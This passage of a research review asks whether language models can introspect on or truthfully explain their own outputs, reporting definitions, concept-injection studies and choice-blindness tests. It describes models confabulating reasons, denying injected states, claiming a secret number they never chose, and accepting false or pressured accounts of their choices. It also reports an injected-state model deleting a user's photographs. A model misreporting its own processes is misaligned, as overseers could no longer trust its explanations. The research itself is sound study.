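Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, offer the least demanding definition. They call a model's statement about itself introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links the two. They applied this definition to two conversations with Google's Gemini models. In one, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which supposedly included reading the poem aloud several times. It could not have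 done this, and Comșa and Shanahan think it was imitating human writers' accounts of their work. In the other, they asked Gemini to estimate its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. At a low setting, Gemini wrote that its answers had been consistent and focused, and that its temperature was therefore relatively low. They accept this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the text and the text affected the estimate.

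Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He reads it and correctly says that he has a fever. His body temperature caused his answer, but he has not introspected, and anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that introspection must reveal a system's internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less.

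Explainer B fails this test even though it is accurate and grounded. It finds the deciding input by rerunning the loan program, which anyone with a copy of the program could do just as easily.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as having privileged access to information if the model can use it and an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts can't reliably recover it. The paper compares this to hunger, which you can feel but others have to infer from your face or your words. The two definitions give different results for models with public weights. Anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3 can compute all its internal states, so none of them is private in the way that hunger is. Comparing how much work the model and an outsider need still makes sense for such a model, since an outsider may need a great deal of work to find a particular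 fact among those numbers.

Lindsey adds two conditions to accuracy and grounding. First, the state must influence the statement inside the model rather than through text the model has already written, which rules out the temperature estimate. Second, the model must represent the state as its own before putting it into words. To see why, suppose an experimenter stimulates a part of the network that makes the word "love" more likely, then asks the model what it is thinking about. The model writes "I am thinking about", as it would have without the stimulation, and then "love", because that is now the most likely word. The statement is true and the stimulation caused it, but the model did not represent the state as its own before writing the word.

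Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make a similar demand but set a higher standard of evidence. They require privileged access and "second-order computation", in which the model produces the statement from a representation of its own representations. Everything a model writes depends on its internal states, so that dependence is not enough to make a statement introspective. A model that labels a film review as positive uses its internal states, for example, but nobody would call that introspection. Singh and colleagues also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number in the network gets too large. The rule could be right every time without monitoring anything as a state of the model. They conclude that accuracy can never settle whether a statement is introspective, and that researchers need evidence about the model's internal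 organisation.

The definitions give different verdicts on the same cases:

| Definition | "Postcode", from explainer C | A correct temperature estimate based on the text | "I am thinking about love" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | no | yes | yes |
| Song and colleagues | no | no | probably |
| Lindsey | no | no | no |
| Singh and colleagues | no | no | no |

Which definition to use depends on what someone wants to know. An applicant who asks why a model refused a loan needs an accurate and grounded statement, whether or not an outsider could have worked out the same thing. Privileged access matters to someone deciding whether to ask the model or run tests on it instead. Second-order computation matters for claims that a model is aware of itself, but the rule that prints "my activations were altered" would work well as a warning without it.

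### Theories of human self-knowledge

Philosophers have long had a similar disagreement about people. On the traditional view, introspection is immediate and gives each person privileged access to their own mind. D. M. Armstrong and others compare it to perception, describing it as an inner sense that scans mental states. David Rosenthal holds instead that people know their mental states by having further thoughts about them. Singh and colleagues criticise claims that language models have a capacity of either kind. Lindsey's fourth condition is also related to these accounts, since it requires a representation of the state itself.

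Other philosophers, including Peter Carruthers, think that people learn about their own minds largely by inference, as they learn about other people's. Comșa and Shanahan modelled their definition on this view. Psychology experiments showing that people often misstate the causes of their own behaviour support it. If the view is right, a model that rereads a conversation and concludes that it has been flattering the user is learning about itself much as people do. But people can also draw on memories of things they never said aloud, whereas the model is relying on a conversation that the user can also read and may judge better.

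Alex Byrne defends a third theory, on which self-knowledge is "transparent". You find out whether you believe it will rain by considering the weather, not your own mind. A model could answer "Do you think this applicant will default?" in the same way, by assessing the applicant. Its answer would then depend on the states that make up its assessment, without a separate mechanism for inspecting them. This gives models an easy way to make grounded statements about what they currently represent as true. The same procedure goes wrong when the model is asked why it refused the loan an hour ago. Reviewing the applicant's file again turns up reasons against the loan, which serve as a justification but may not have caused the refusal.

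### Whether models know more about themselves than outsiders do

Song and colleagues tested the temperature estimate on two GPT-4 models and two Gemini models. They asked each model to write a factual, plain or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures), and then to say whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, regardless of the real setting. In a second experiment, each model judged the temperature used for its own sentences and for sentences by the other models. The models did no better than guessing in either case, and they had no advantage on their own sentences.

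A model could have had an advantage over another model in this test, even though the program applies the temperature after the last layer and so no internal state contains it. A model's internal states reflect the probability it gave each possible next word, and at a high temperature the program draws unlikely words more often. The model could therefore check how probable it had found the words in its sentence, which another model would have to estimate. There is no sign that these models did so.

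Other comparisons have given mixed results. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues, who trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. But when other researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched its own word probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Song and co-workers have argued that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that each model is most similar to itself. This might also be why a model's own explanations predicted its answers slightly better than other models' explanations did.

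*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to how they would respond, although this skill does not transfer easily between tasks. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

A task may seem to need privileged access to a model's internal states when it can be solved without it. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's own internal states, showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new ones. It did well, which suggested that it was consulting those states. Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on only the numbers that represent the words before any layer of the model processes them, and these did as well as the model or better. When they used labels that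 still came from the internal states but no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than if it had always given the more common label.

### Preferences learned from choices alone

Atkinson and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their invented characters random preferences, which no model could guess from the question. After training on choices alone, both the early and the late version of their model chose well, but only the late version described its preferences accurately. Those descriptions might still have been ungrounded, because training could have left two separate records of a character's preferences, such as Gregor Samsa's preferences in washing machines, with one used for choosing and the other for describing. Changing the first record would then leave the description unchanged.

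To find out, they looked for shared causes:

1. They trained a small set of extra weights for one new character on top of the early version, and another set on top of the late version with the same data. They kept 32 such pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the late version described its preferences accurately.
2. They turned the extra weights up gradually from zero and calculated how much each part contributed to the model's choices. They did the same for its stated preferences.
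3. This gave two lists of scores for each model. They measured the similarity of the two lists on a scale where 1 means that the same parts mattered in the same proportions and 0 means that the lists are unrelated.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Atkinson and colleagues also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other task. In the accurate models, they needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect. This test is closer to swapping the loan program's weights, because it changes the model and measures how its statements change.

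They also have some evidence about why the descriptions became accurate. When they removed the newly trained weights layer by layer, the late version lost its preferences 5 to 6 layers sooner than the early version, which suggests that the late version stored them earlier in the network. A smaller model with 40 layers never learned to describe its preferences accurately when they trained all of its layers, but it did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Perhaps a preference has to be stored early enough for the later layers to use it in producing a description.

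The test distinguishes groups of models but cannot show which group a single model belongs to, because the two groups' similarity scores overlap. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", as explainer C is. The preferences were also very simple, since the model only had to weigh and add five attributes.

The model made its choices and described its preferences in separate conversations, so the description could not draw on the internal states of any particular choice. It may be grounded in a preference stored in the weights, which the model may have described transparently, by considering what Gregor would want. "Noise matters a great deal to Gregor" would then be a grounded statement. The experiment did not test claims about a single run, such as "I chose this machine just now because it was quieter."

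### Concept injection

To test statements about a single run, an experimenter has to change the model's internal state without changing the text. Lindsey does this by injecting concepts. He records a Claude model's internal states when it receives the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for other words. The difference is a list of numbers that represents bread. He then tells the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network, adds the list to its internal states in one layer, and asks whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about.

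Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model said it noticed something before it mentioned the concept, because otherwise the model could have inferred the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general push towards agreement does not explain the result. In one failed trial, he injected the concept "ocean", and the model denied noticing anything but said that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

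In another experiment, Lindsey gave the model a sentence unrelated to bread, inserted "bread" as its reply, and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. When he had also injected the concept of bread into its internal states *before* the inserted reply, it more often called the word intentional and made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the reply did not have this effect. The model's statement about its intention therefore depended on its earlier internal states and not only on the visible text. The experiment also shows that a statement can be grounded in an internal state even when the reason given for it is a confabulation.

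One part of a sentence can be grounded while another is not. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. In the best layer, 54% of the Qwen model's readable replies reported an injection, but the share naming the right concept did not exceed 14% in any layer. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Partial access to the content should have produced mistakes related to the injected concept, but the mistakes were unrelated to it.

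Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and then guesses what it is. Its guesses can be correct because the injection itself makes the concept's name a likelier word, as in the "love" example. Correct guesses became much rarer when Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began. They also found that injections could make the model say things that were certainly false. With one setting, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than that, so some real detection seems to remain, but only in certain layers.

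A model's denials are also statements about itself, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how they arise. In a Gemma 3 model, some internal features respond to an injection and suppress others that produce the answer "No". When the researchers removed a direction in the model's internal states that is involved in refusing requests, the model detected injections in 64% of trials, up from 11%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7%. So the unmodified model often answered "No" although it contained the information for a correct "Yes". The researchers suspect that training had taught it to deny having thoughts.

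### What the models are detecting

Singh and colleagues argue that Lindsey's design cannot separate two explanations of the detections, because "someone altered my internal states" and "something unusual is going on" are always true together in his trials. They added trials in which nobody altered the internal states and only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, by telling the model that it was obsessed with the concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

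Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, detecting some injections with very few false alarms. But they also often labelled the prompt-only trials as injections, possibly because they had only two answers to choose from and neither described what had happened. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama then did little better than chance, mostly choosing "injection", and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

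Lindsey's trials established a causal link between the internal state and the statement. This result doesn't challenge that link, but it does undermine the content of the statement. The model wrote that it had detected an injected thought, but the evidence supports only something like "my state is unusual for this context". Singh and colleagues grant that a real monitor might also be unable to tell where a disturbance came from, so their experiment does not show that the models lack a monitor. They could not test Lindsey's own models, because nobody outside Anthropic can alter those models' internal states.

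*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* replies that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection, provided that the report is grounded, depends on an internal route and is more than the disturbance turning directly into a word. Its researchers asked three models with 4 to 12 billion weights to locate an anomaly as well as detect it. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text and asked for the position's number, or "none". The models were right in 44% to 66% of the trials with an injection, compared with 10% for guessing. The test was favourable because the researchers had selected the concepts that worked best.

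They also found one or two attention heads in each model that help select the position. When they made those heads attend to a different position, the models most often reported that position instead. This is some of the best evidence of grounding in the field, because changing one link in the chain changed the answer in a predictable way.

A model can be grounded in this way without much insight into itself. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed one of nine sentences inside an OLMo model with 32 billion weights and asked the model which one. They also trained a simple probe to answer from the model's internal states. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98% of the time, while the model did no better than chance. By the end of basic training, the probe was right 99% of the time and the model 90%. Even in an untrained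 network with random weights, the probe was right 37% of the time, about three times the chance rate.

The location of such a disturbance is therefore relatively easy to detect, and a model that reports it may be unable to report anything harder, such as which facts led it to refuse a loan. Performance depended heavily on the set-up. When Rubin and colleagues disturbed a slightly later layer, the finished model's score fell from 90% to 38%. They also did not show that the model relies on the same information as their probe.

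### Injected pain states

Location and bread have little effect on what a model does. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) tested whether models report a state that does affect their behaviour. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in the internal states of several open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant things. Ferrara added this direction to three models with 7 to 32 billion weights while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked each model whether anything had changed and had it choose between pain, sadness, fear, an unemotional push and nothing.

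The injected pain changed the text the models wrote, so a model could have recognised the state by rereading its answer. Ferrara therefore asked the same questions about the same altered text without the injected state. Any report of pain that depended on the state itself should have appeared only when the state was injected.

Injecting an emotional state almost never led a model to name the right emotion. For the smaller models, in 106 of 108 combinations of model, emotion, wording and strength, the version with the injected state was never the only one to name the right emotion. The largest model never named pain in 2,880 trials. Ferrara then kept the pain direction switched on while the models read and answered the question. At about the strength that Tagliabue and colleagues had used, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials.

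The information was available inside the models, since a probe could tell pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy at the point where the answer began. After a little extra training, the models reported the state correctly on every new task, although the text was identical in all conditions. The state also affected behaviour. When the largest model had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials with the pain direction and in 16% to 29% with the sadness direction.

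The many answers that nothing had changed were therefore false, whatever the state should be called, and ungrounded, because the models gave the same answer whether or not the state was present. It is less clear that "pain" would have been the right answer. With the direction switched on, one model completed "I feel" with words such as "guilty" and "stupid", and never with a word for physical pain. At a higher strength, the Qwen models' answers read more like sadness. A model that didn't say "pain" may have left out a label that doesn't fit the state very well.

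An earlier study, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), found that eight open models could not tell real alterations of their internal states from sham ones. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it stated lower confidence in that answer when the alteration was real. Its internal state therefore had some effect on what it wrote, but none on the answer a user would read first.

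Size may explain part of the conflict with Lindsey's results, because Lederman and Mahowald's open models were much larger than Ferrara's. It can't explain all of it, since models with 4 to 12 billion weights correctly named the position of a strong disturbance in a short list, though the researchers had chosen concepts that the models located well. Ferrara's models had to name an emotion, and Lindsey's method also leaves this part of the task most open to doubt.

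### Ratings that change with the wording

Companies do not let outsiders inject states into their most advanced models, but outsiders can still vary the text they give a model and see whether its statements change when they should not. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 an impossible task in which they had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt and gave a new reason each time. With each action, the models also had to rate their own state from 1 ("at ease") to 7 ("maximum distress").

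In some runs, the models could use a tool described as clearing internal caches and returning the model to a neutral state. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. After a model used it, its next distress rating fell by an average of 1.17 points. In one case, Claude went from "frustrated" and a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" and a 3. In other runs, a tool with a neutral description lowered the ratings much less, and it did not lower Claude's at all. Szeider then gave the reset tool a neutral message but kept its soothing description, and the ratings fell just as much. The effect persisted in two of the four models even when they were explicitly told to ignore such language and rate only the progress of the task.

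The task was as hopeless after the reset as before it, so these ratings are a poor guide to how a task is going. They could still be grounded in an internal state. The soothing description might have changed only the number that the model wrote, or it might have changed an internal state that the number correctly reflected. Similarly, a patient who feels better after taking a sugar pill can accurately report feeling better. Szeider acknowledges both possibilities. Only the companies that run these four models can do the test needed to decide between them, which is to measure the model's internal states before and after the reset, then alter those states directly and see whether the rating changes.

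## Explanations a model gives after it has answered

The question "Why did you say that?" is about the state a model was in when it wrote its answer, whereas a distress rating is about the model's state as it writes the rating. Whether the model can answer the question truthfully depends partly on how much of the earlier state remains.

### What is left of the original cause

Suppose a model refuses a loan and the user asks why. The program adds the question to the conversation, and the model computes internal states for the new tokens. In each layer, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to select which earlier tokens to draw on and takes in their values. Servers store both lists in a key-value cache.

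Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the user's later question doesn't change the numbers stored for the application and the answer. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) states this property formally. The cache of these numbers holds no information beyond the text, as Kocakir and Ugurdag note in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026), but it does hold conclusions that a reader would have to work out again.

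In an example from *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026), a prompt gives the status of an order as "shipped", which means the model should deny a request. The model works this out while reading and stores the conclusion in the keys and values of later punctuation marks and line breaks. When the researchers updated only the keys and values of the status, the decision barely changed, because the model was relying on the old conclusion.

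A model's design limits how much of what it worked out while answering can be used in its explanation. At each layer, the model can use information from earlier tokens only if it was computed in a lower layer. In a standard model with 93 layers, anything worked out in layer 90 during the answer can therefore influence only the last three layers of the computation that writes the explanation, which may be too late to put it into words.

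Removing text from the conversation can destroy more of the trace. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes models that summarise each block of their reasoning and then continue without the block. When the researchers recomputed the cached states from the summaries alone, performance fell by 15 percentage points, even though the wording was the same, because the original states had carried information from the missing reasoning. A similar loss should occur when a service removes a model's reasoning and recomputes the states of its answer. The model then has to explain the answer from states that differ from those that produced it.

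### Sarkar's argument that such text never explains

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that when a user asks a model to explain its output, the model never explains how it produced that output. He means an explanation of the mechanism, which would have to reflect things such as the training data, the weights or the internal states involved. He describes the model's reply as "simply another execution of the language model", in which the model makes a further series of next-token predictions without inspecting the first series. He holds that this is also true when the user requests the answer and the explanation in a single prompt. He calls the reply an "exoplanation" because it stands outside the output it is about, and he thinks that even "justification" implies too much reflection.

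The word "never" depends on a condition. Sarkar writes that *if* the model has no access to information about the prediction process while it writes the explanation, it is "theoretically impossible" for the explanation to reflect that process. This is true, and examples are explainers A and C, which print the same word whatever the loan program does. But a language model does have access to some of that information, because the second execution draws on keys and values from the first. Experiments are needed to find out whether the model uses them to explain itself.

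Sarkar also cites the New York lawyers who submitted a legal brief containing cases ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and got a confident reply that they were. The episode shows how persuasive such a reply can be, but it is weak evidence on whether a model can explain its own behaviour, because the lawyers did not ask how ChatGPT had produced the cases.

### Reporting where an answer came from

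*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use their earlier states when they describe the source of an answer. A model read a one-sentence document, answered a factual question, and then had to report whether its answer came from the document ("context") or from its prior knowledge ("knowledge"). When the document was "The capital of France is Tokyo" and the model was instructed to follow relevant documents, it answered "Tokyo" and reported "context". When the document was "Snow melted slowly on the hills", it answered "Paris" and reported "knowledge".

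A model could report the source correctly by rereading the document when it gets the second question. To rule that out, the researchers removed the document's cached states after the model had answered, or replaced them with those of another document. The models could quote the replacement document, but they never changed their report of the source.

The researchers then paired runs that had the same question and answer, "Paris", but different documents. They copied the cached states of the question and answer from the first run into the second, leaving all the text of the second run unchanged, including its document. In all four models, which had 7 to 32 billion weights, the report switched to match the run the states came from in 100% of eligible cases. Copying states between runs with the same kind of document never changed the report.

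These reports are grounded in the model's earlier state, because changing that state changed the reports while the text stayed fixed. This refutes the claim that such grounding is never possible. It also means that the disclaimer Sarkar wants assistants to give, in which the model calls itself "incapable of explaining my own behaviour", is too strong as a general statement about the model.

The experiment does not show that such reports are usually accurate, because Afendulev and colleagues kept only the runs in which the model had given the expected answer and report, though these were at least 92% of runs in most conditions. The model also had to choose between only two words.

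The expected report may also not always be right. When the document says that the capital of France is Paris, the model reports "context", but it also answers "Paris" when the document is about snow, so by a counterfactual test the document made no difference to the answer. The cached state may record only that a relevant document was available. Afendulev and colleagues leave this open, but they found some connection between the state and the source the model actually uses. When they pushed the states of two models in the same direction *while* the models were answering, the models switched between the document's answer and their own in 51% to 85% of cases, even though the instructions favoured the other source. Random pushes of the same size rarely caused a switch, except in one condition, where they did so in 24% of cases.

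### Explaining a choice that never took place

Models sometimes explain events that did not happen, such as a choice they never made, so no cached state could support the explanation. Shkolnikov ran a guessing game on Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 models with 26 and 27 billion weights. A program showed the model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The runs were identical up to that point, but when the program later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers ranged across all ten.

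In a control, the instructions stated, "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." Both models assigned about 99.9% probability to option 8. When Shkolnikov asked for the value listed under that option instead of its number, they were right in all 160 cases. Another version of the instructions added a reason, that 8 was an even-numbered option, and the models gave that reason when asked why. The models could retain a choice and the reason for it when both were in their input, but in the original game there was no choice to retain.

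In the control, the reason was in the text, so a model could repeat it by reading. The result does not show that a model can report a reason that nobody wrote down.

An earlier study by Luo and colleagues asked models about a secret at several points in a conversation and interpreted their changing answers as a drift in belief. Shkolnikov reproduced the drift in games where no secret had been chosen, but it almost disappeared when the instructions fixed the secret. Without a fixed secret, the models were making up a new answer each time rather than misremembering an earlier choice.

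Kocakir and Ugurdag found similar behaviour in ChatGPT's voice mode, which hosted five games of Bulls-and-Cows for them in November 2026. In this game, the host chooses a five-digit number without repeated digits and, after each guess, says how many digits are correct and in the right place, and how many are correct but misplaced. ChatGPT claimed every time to have chosen a number, but its answers contradicted each other in every game, starting between the fourth and seventh turns. At the end it either named a number that conflicted with most of its answers or said that it had forgotten the number. OpenAI has not documented whether the voice product keeps hidden reasoning between turns, but if there was no stored number, both the numbers it named and its claim to have forgotten were false.

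Consistent answers would not have proved that a number existed. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that starts without a number. At each turn, the host picks a random number that fits all its previous answers and scores the guess against it. The host never contradicts itself, and its games take 5.92 guesses on average, the same as with an honest host. At the end it can name a number that fits every answer, although it did not choose that number at the start. A model can similarly invent a reason at the end of a conversation that fits everything it has written. Kocakir and Ugurdag propose that a separate program choose the number and publish a coded fingerprint of it before the first guess. The fingerprint does not reveal the number, but the player can use it afterwards to check that the number never changed.

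In the guessing game, the model never chose a secret number, so it can't truthfully report having chosen one. But when a model has refused a loan, something made that refusal likely, and the states involved may still be in the cache. The guessing game therefore doesn't rule out truthful reports of what made an answer likely.

### When chance picks the answer

Even those reports depend on the random draw. For the application with a 73% chance of approval and a 27% chance of refusal, most runs add "approved" to the conversation, and a user who then asks why gets the points in the applicant's favour, such as a steady income. The other runs add "refused", and a user who asks why gets the points against, such as a short credit history.

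Both explanations may cite considerations that affected the probabilities, but each includes only those that favour its own outcome. A truthful account of the refusal would have to mention that the model had been more likely to approve. The problem is small when one answer has 99% of the probability and serious when the decision is close.

Shkolnikov also let the draw select one of the ten options and added the result to the conversation. The models then favoured that option in about 99% of cases, and their explanations defended it. In another experiment, the models answered yes-or-no questions about an equipment log. The usual sampling settings often ruled out the false answer, but when they did not, about one reply in five was false, even though the models could score the true answer higher. A model asked to justify one of these false replies would be defending an answer it had ranked below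 the true one.

A model also becomes more confident in its answer once that answer is in the conversation. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion weights. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice that supposedly came from another model, and could then change its answer. It changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the researchers hid its first answer, but in only 13.1% when they left it visible. The effect largely disappeared when they attributed the first answer to a different model. A model that explains its answer is therefore arguing for something it favours more strongly than it did when it answered.

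### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A model can also misdescribe the process that produced its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The model used two paths at the same time. One estimated that the sum was near 92, the other worked out that its last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

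The school method gives 95, so the model's text is a good justification of the answer, but it is a wrong description of the model's procedure. A reader might not be able to tell this from the model's sums alone, even when it makes mistakes. For example, forgetting to carry the 1 gives 85, and so does combining the right last digit with an estimate that is ten too low.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding during training, which nobody had described in writing. Anthropic also acknowledges that its tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, so the researchers could have missed other steps. But the two paths they found combine to produce the answer, and the model's explanation included neither.

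The contrast with the document experiment may arise because keeping track of whether an answer came from a document could help a model follow instructions about documents, whereas keeping track of how it adds would not help it add. If so, explanations should be better grounded when a model needs the same information for another task.

### Stockings and swapped photographs

People also misreport the causes of their choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977. They asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and they cited differences in quality that did not exist. The Qwen model that said it chose *Phineas and Ferb* for its popularity made the same kind of mistake,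 since the show's place at the top of a list mattered much more to the choice.

In later experiments, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces, asked them to choose one, and secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they often gave detailed reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness.

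Wu repeated the experiment with text. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot replies and chose the better one. Four times, each person then saw the reply they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and was asked to justify it. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant chose a reply that connected Lucifer's name "morning star" with the planet Venus, but then praised the rejected reply, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

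Some people who did not object to the swap still gave reasons that matched the reply they had originally chosen, so their original choice still influenced what they wrote. The 91% may also overstate how poorly people know their own preferences. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing ratings only 56.1% of the time, barely better than guessing (50%), so many of them may have had only a slight preference to remember. Wu also counted a swap as noticed only if the participant explicitly said so, and 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps during or after the task.

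### Models told that they chose the other option

Wu then gave 200 such pairs to each of fifteen language models. Each model chose a reply and explained its choice. The next message calmly congratulated it on preferring the other reply and asked what made that reply stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 first criticised one reply as unhelpful and repetitive. When told it had preferred that reply, it praised the reply as focused and clear.

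Most of these models did far better than Wu's human participants, but they had the advantage that their own choice and reasons were still in the conversation, whereas the participants could see only the swapped reply. In a second version, Wu limited the model's first message to the label of its choice, with no reasons. The share of false claims that DeepSeek-R1 accepted rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models and fell in one, while six still rejected nearly every false claim.

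Wu concludes that some models detect the swap by matching it against the words they wrote earlier, and that others reread the two replies and judge them again. Either way, the test does not show whether a model can use the states that led to its choice. In the second version, the label was still in the conversation, so a model could reject the false claim by reading the label. When DeepSeek-R1 accepted the claim, it did so despite visible text that contradicted it.

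Pressure had a much larger effect than false congratulations. In a separate condition, the user correctly named the model's choice but called the other reply much better and suggested that the model reconsider. About half of the thirteen models with usable results switched in over 90% of cases. Changing an answer is not the same as misremembering it, but if the user then asks for reasons, the model defends an answer that the user suggested.

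### Words put in a model's mouth

A harder test is to insert words into the model's own reply, so that the conversation contains a false record. Lindsey distinguishes two ways a model might detect this. It could judge from the text alone how likely it would have been to write those words, or it could check what its earlier internal states had predicted. Altering those states through concept injection made a Claude model accept an inserted word as its own, which is evidence that the model partly relies on those states.

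Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models recognise text inserted into their earlier output, using harmless preferences such as independent or blockbuster video games. They kept only questions that the model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text that argued for the opposite choice and asked the model whether all the earlier text was its own. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had written itself. With the most effective prompt, it recognised 95% of the insertions into its reasoning. The model therefore often had the information it needed to recognise an insertion, even when its usual answer did not reflect this.

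The information a model uses to judge whether it wrote something may have little to do with remembering. Wang and colleagues found that models were more likely to recognise inserted text when its style was unlike their own. In long records of coding work, hidden formatting tags left in the text by the test software also affected the answers. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successes. A model's claim to have written something can evidently be an inference from style or success, and any reason it then gives for having written it depends on that inference.

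*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested how models responded to smaller changes without being asked about them. As each of 19 open models answered simple factual questions, a program replaced every "the" in its reply with an unrelated word, such as "scarf". The tokens that followed became less predictable in all 19 models, but the models stated that a word had been replaced in fewer than 0.1% of replies. Many replies became incoherent. When a model commented on the odd word, it usually attributed it to a typing error, a mistake in the user's question or its own sense of humour. Gemma 3 explained the word "scarf" by saying "I was trying to be playful". A Qwen model apologised for writing "Rowboat" and said it had meant to write "That's all!"

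An odd word makes the text after it harder to predict, whoever chose the word, so the change in predictability does not show that the models detected tampering. Nobody had told the models that tampering was possible, and a joke or a slip is a reasonable guess from the text alone. But the motives they stated were certainly false, because the program had chosen the words. Researchers seldom know the real cause of an output with certainty, so few cases of confabulation are this clear.

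### The reply that people are no better

A defender of models can reply that people invent reasons too, and nobody concludes that human explanations are worthless. This is a good answer to anyone who concludes from a few failures, such as the addition example, that models can never report how they reached a result. By the same reasoning, the stockings study would prove that people can never report why they chose something.

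Pointing out that people also give false explanations is a poor answer to someone who needs to know whether a particular explanation is true. If an applicant's postcode decided the outcome but the model gave her income as the reason, she gains nothing from learning that a human clerk might have done the same. The comparison is about how much to trust models and people, and an explanation is still wrong even if a person would have made the same mistake.

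The human experiments also do not establish that people are generally as unreliable as models. They used choices that meant little to participants, such as those between identical stockings or strangers' faces. When researchers reversed people's stated moral and political opinions, on which they had firmer views, participants noticed in 33% to 50% of trials. Someone who turned down a job because of the commute can usually remember thinking about the commute before deciding. A model can draw on its earlier states within a conversation, but it may lose them when a service removes its reasoning.

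Some of the models' errors have no close human counterpart. The models in the guessing game reported choices they had never made, whereas a person who invents a reason for choosing a face has at least chosen one. Because models learn to explain themselves from human writing, they can also give a human reason for a process that was nothing like a human one, as Claude did when it said it had carried the 1.

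A model's explanation is also easier to check than a person's. A tester can restore a model's exact input, change the order of a list in it and run the model again, but nobody can return a shopper to the moment before she chose her stockings and rearrange the pairs.

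## Reasoning a model writes before it answers

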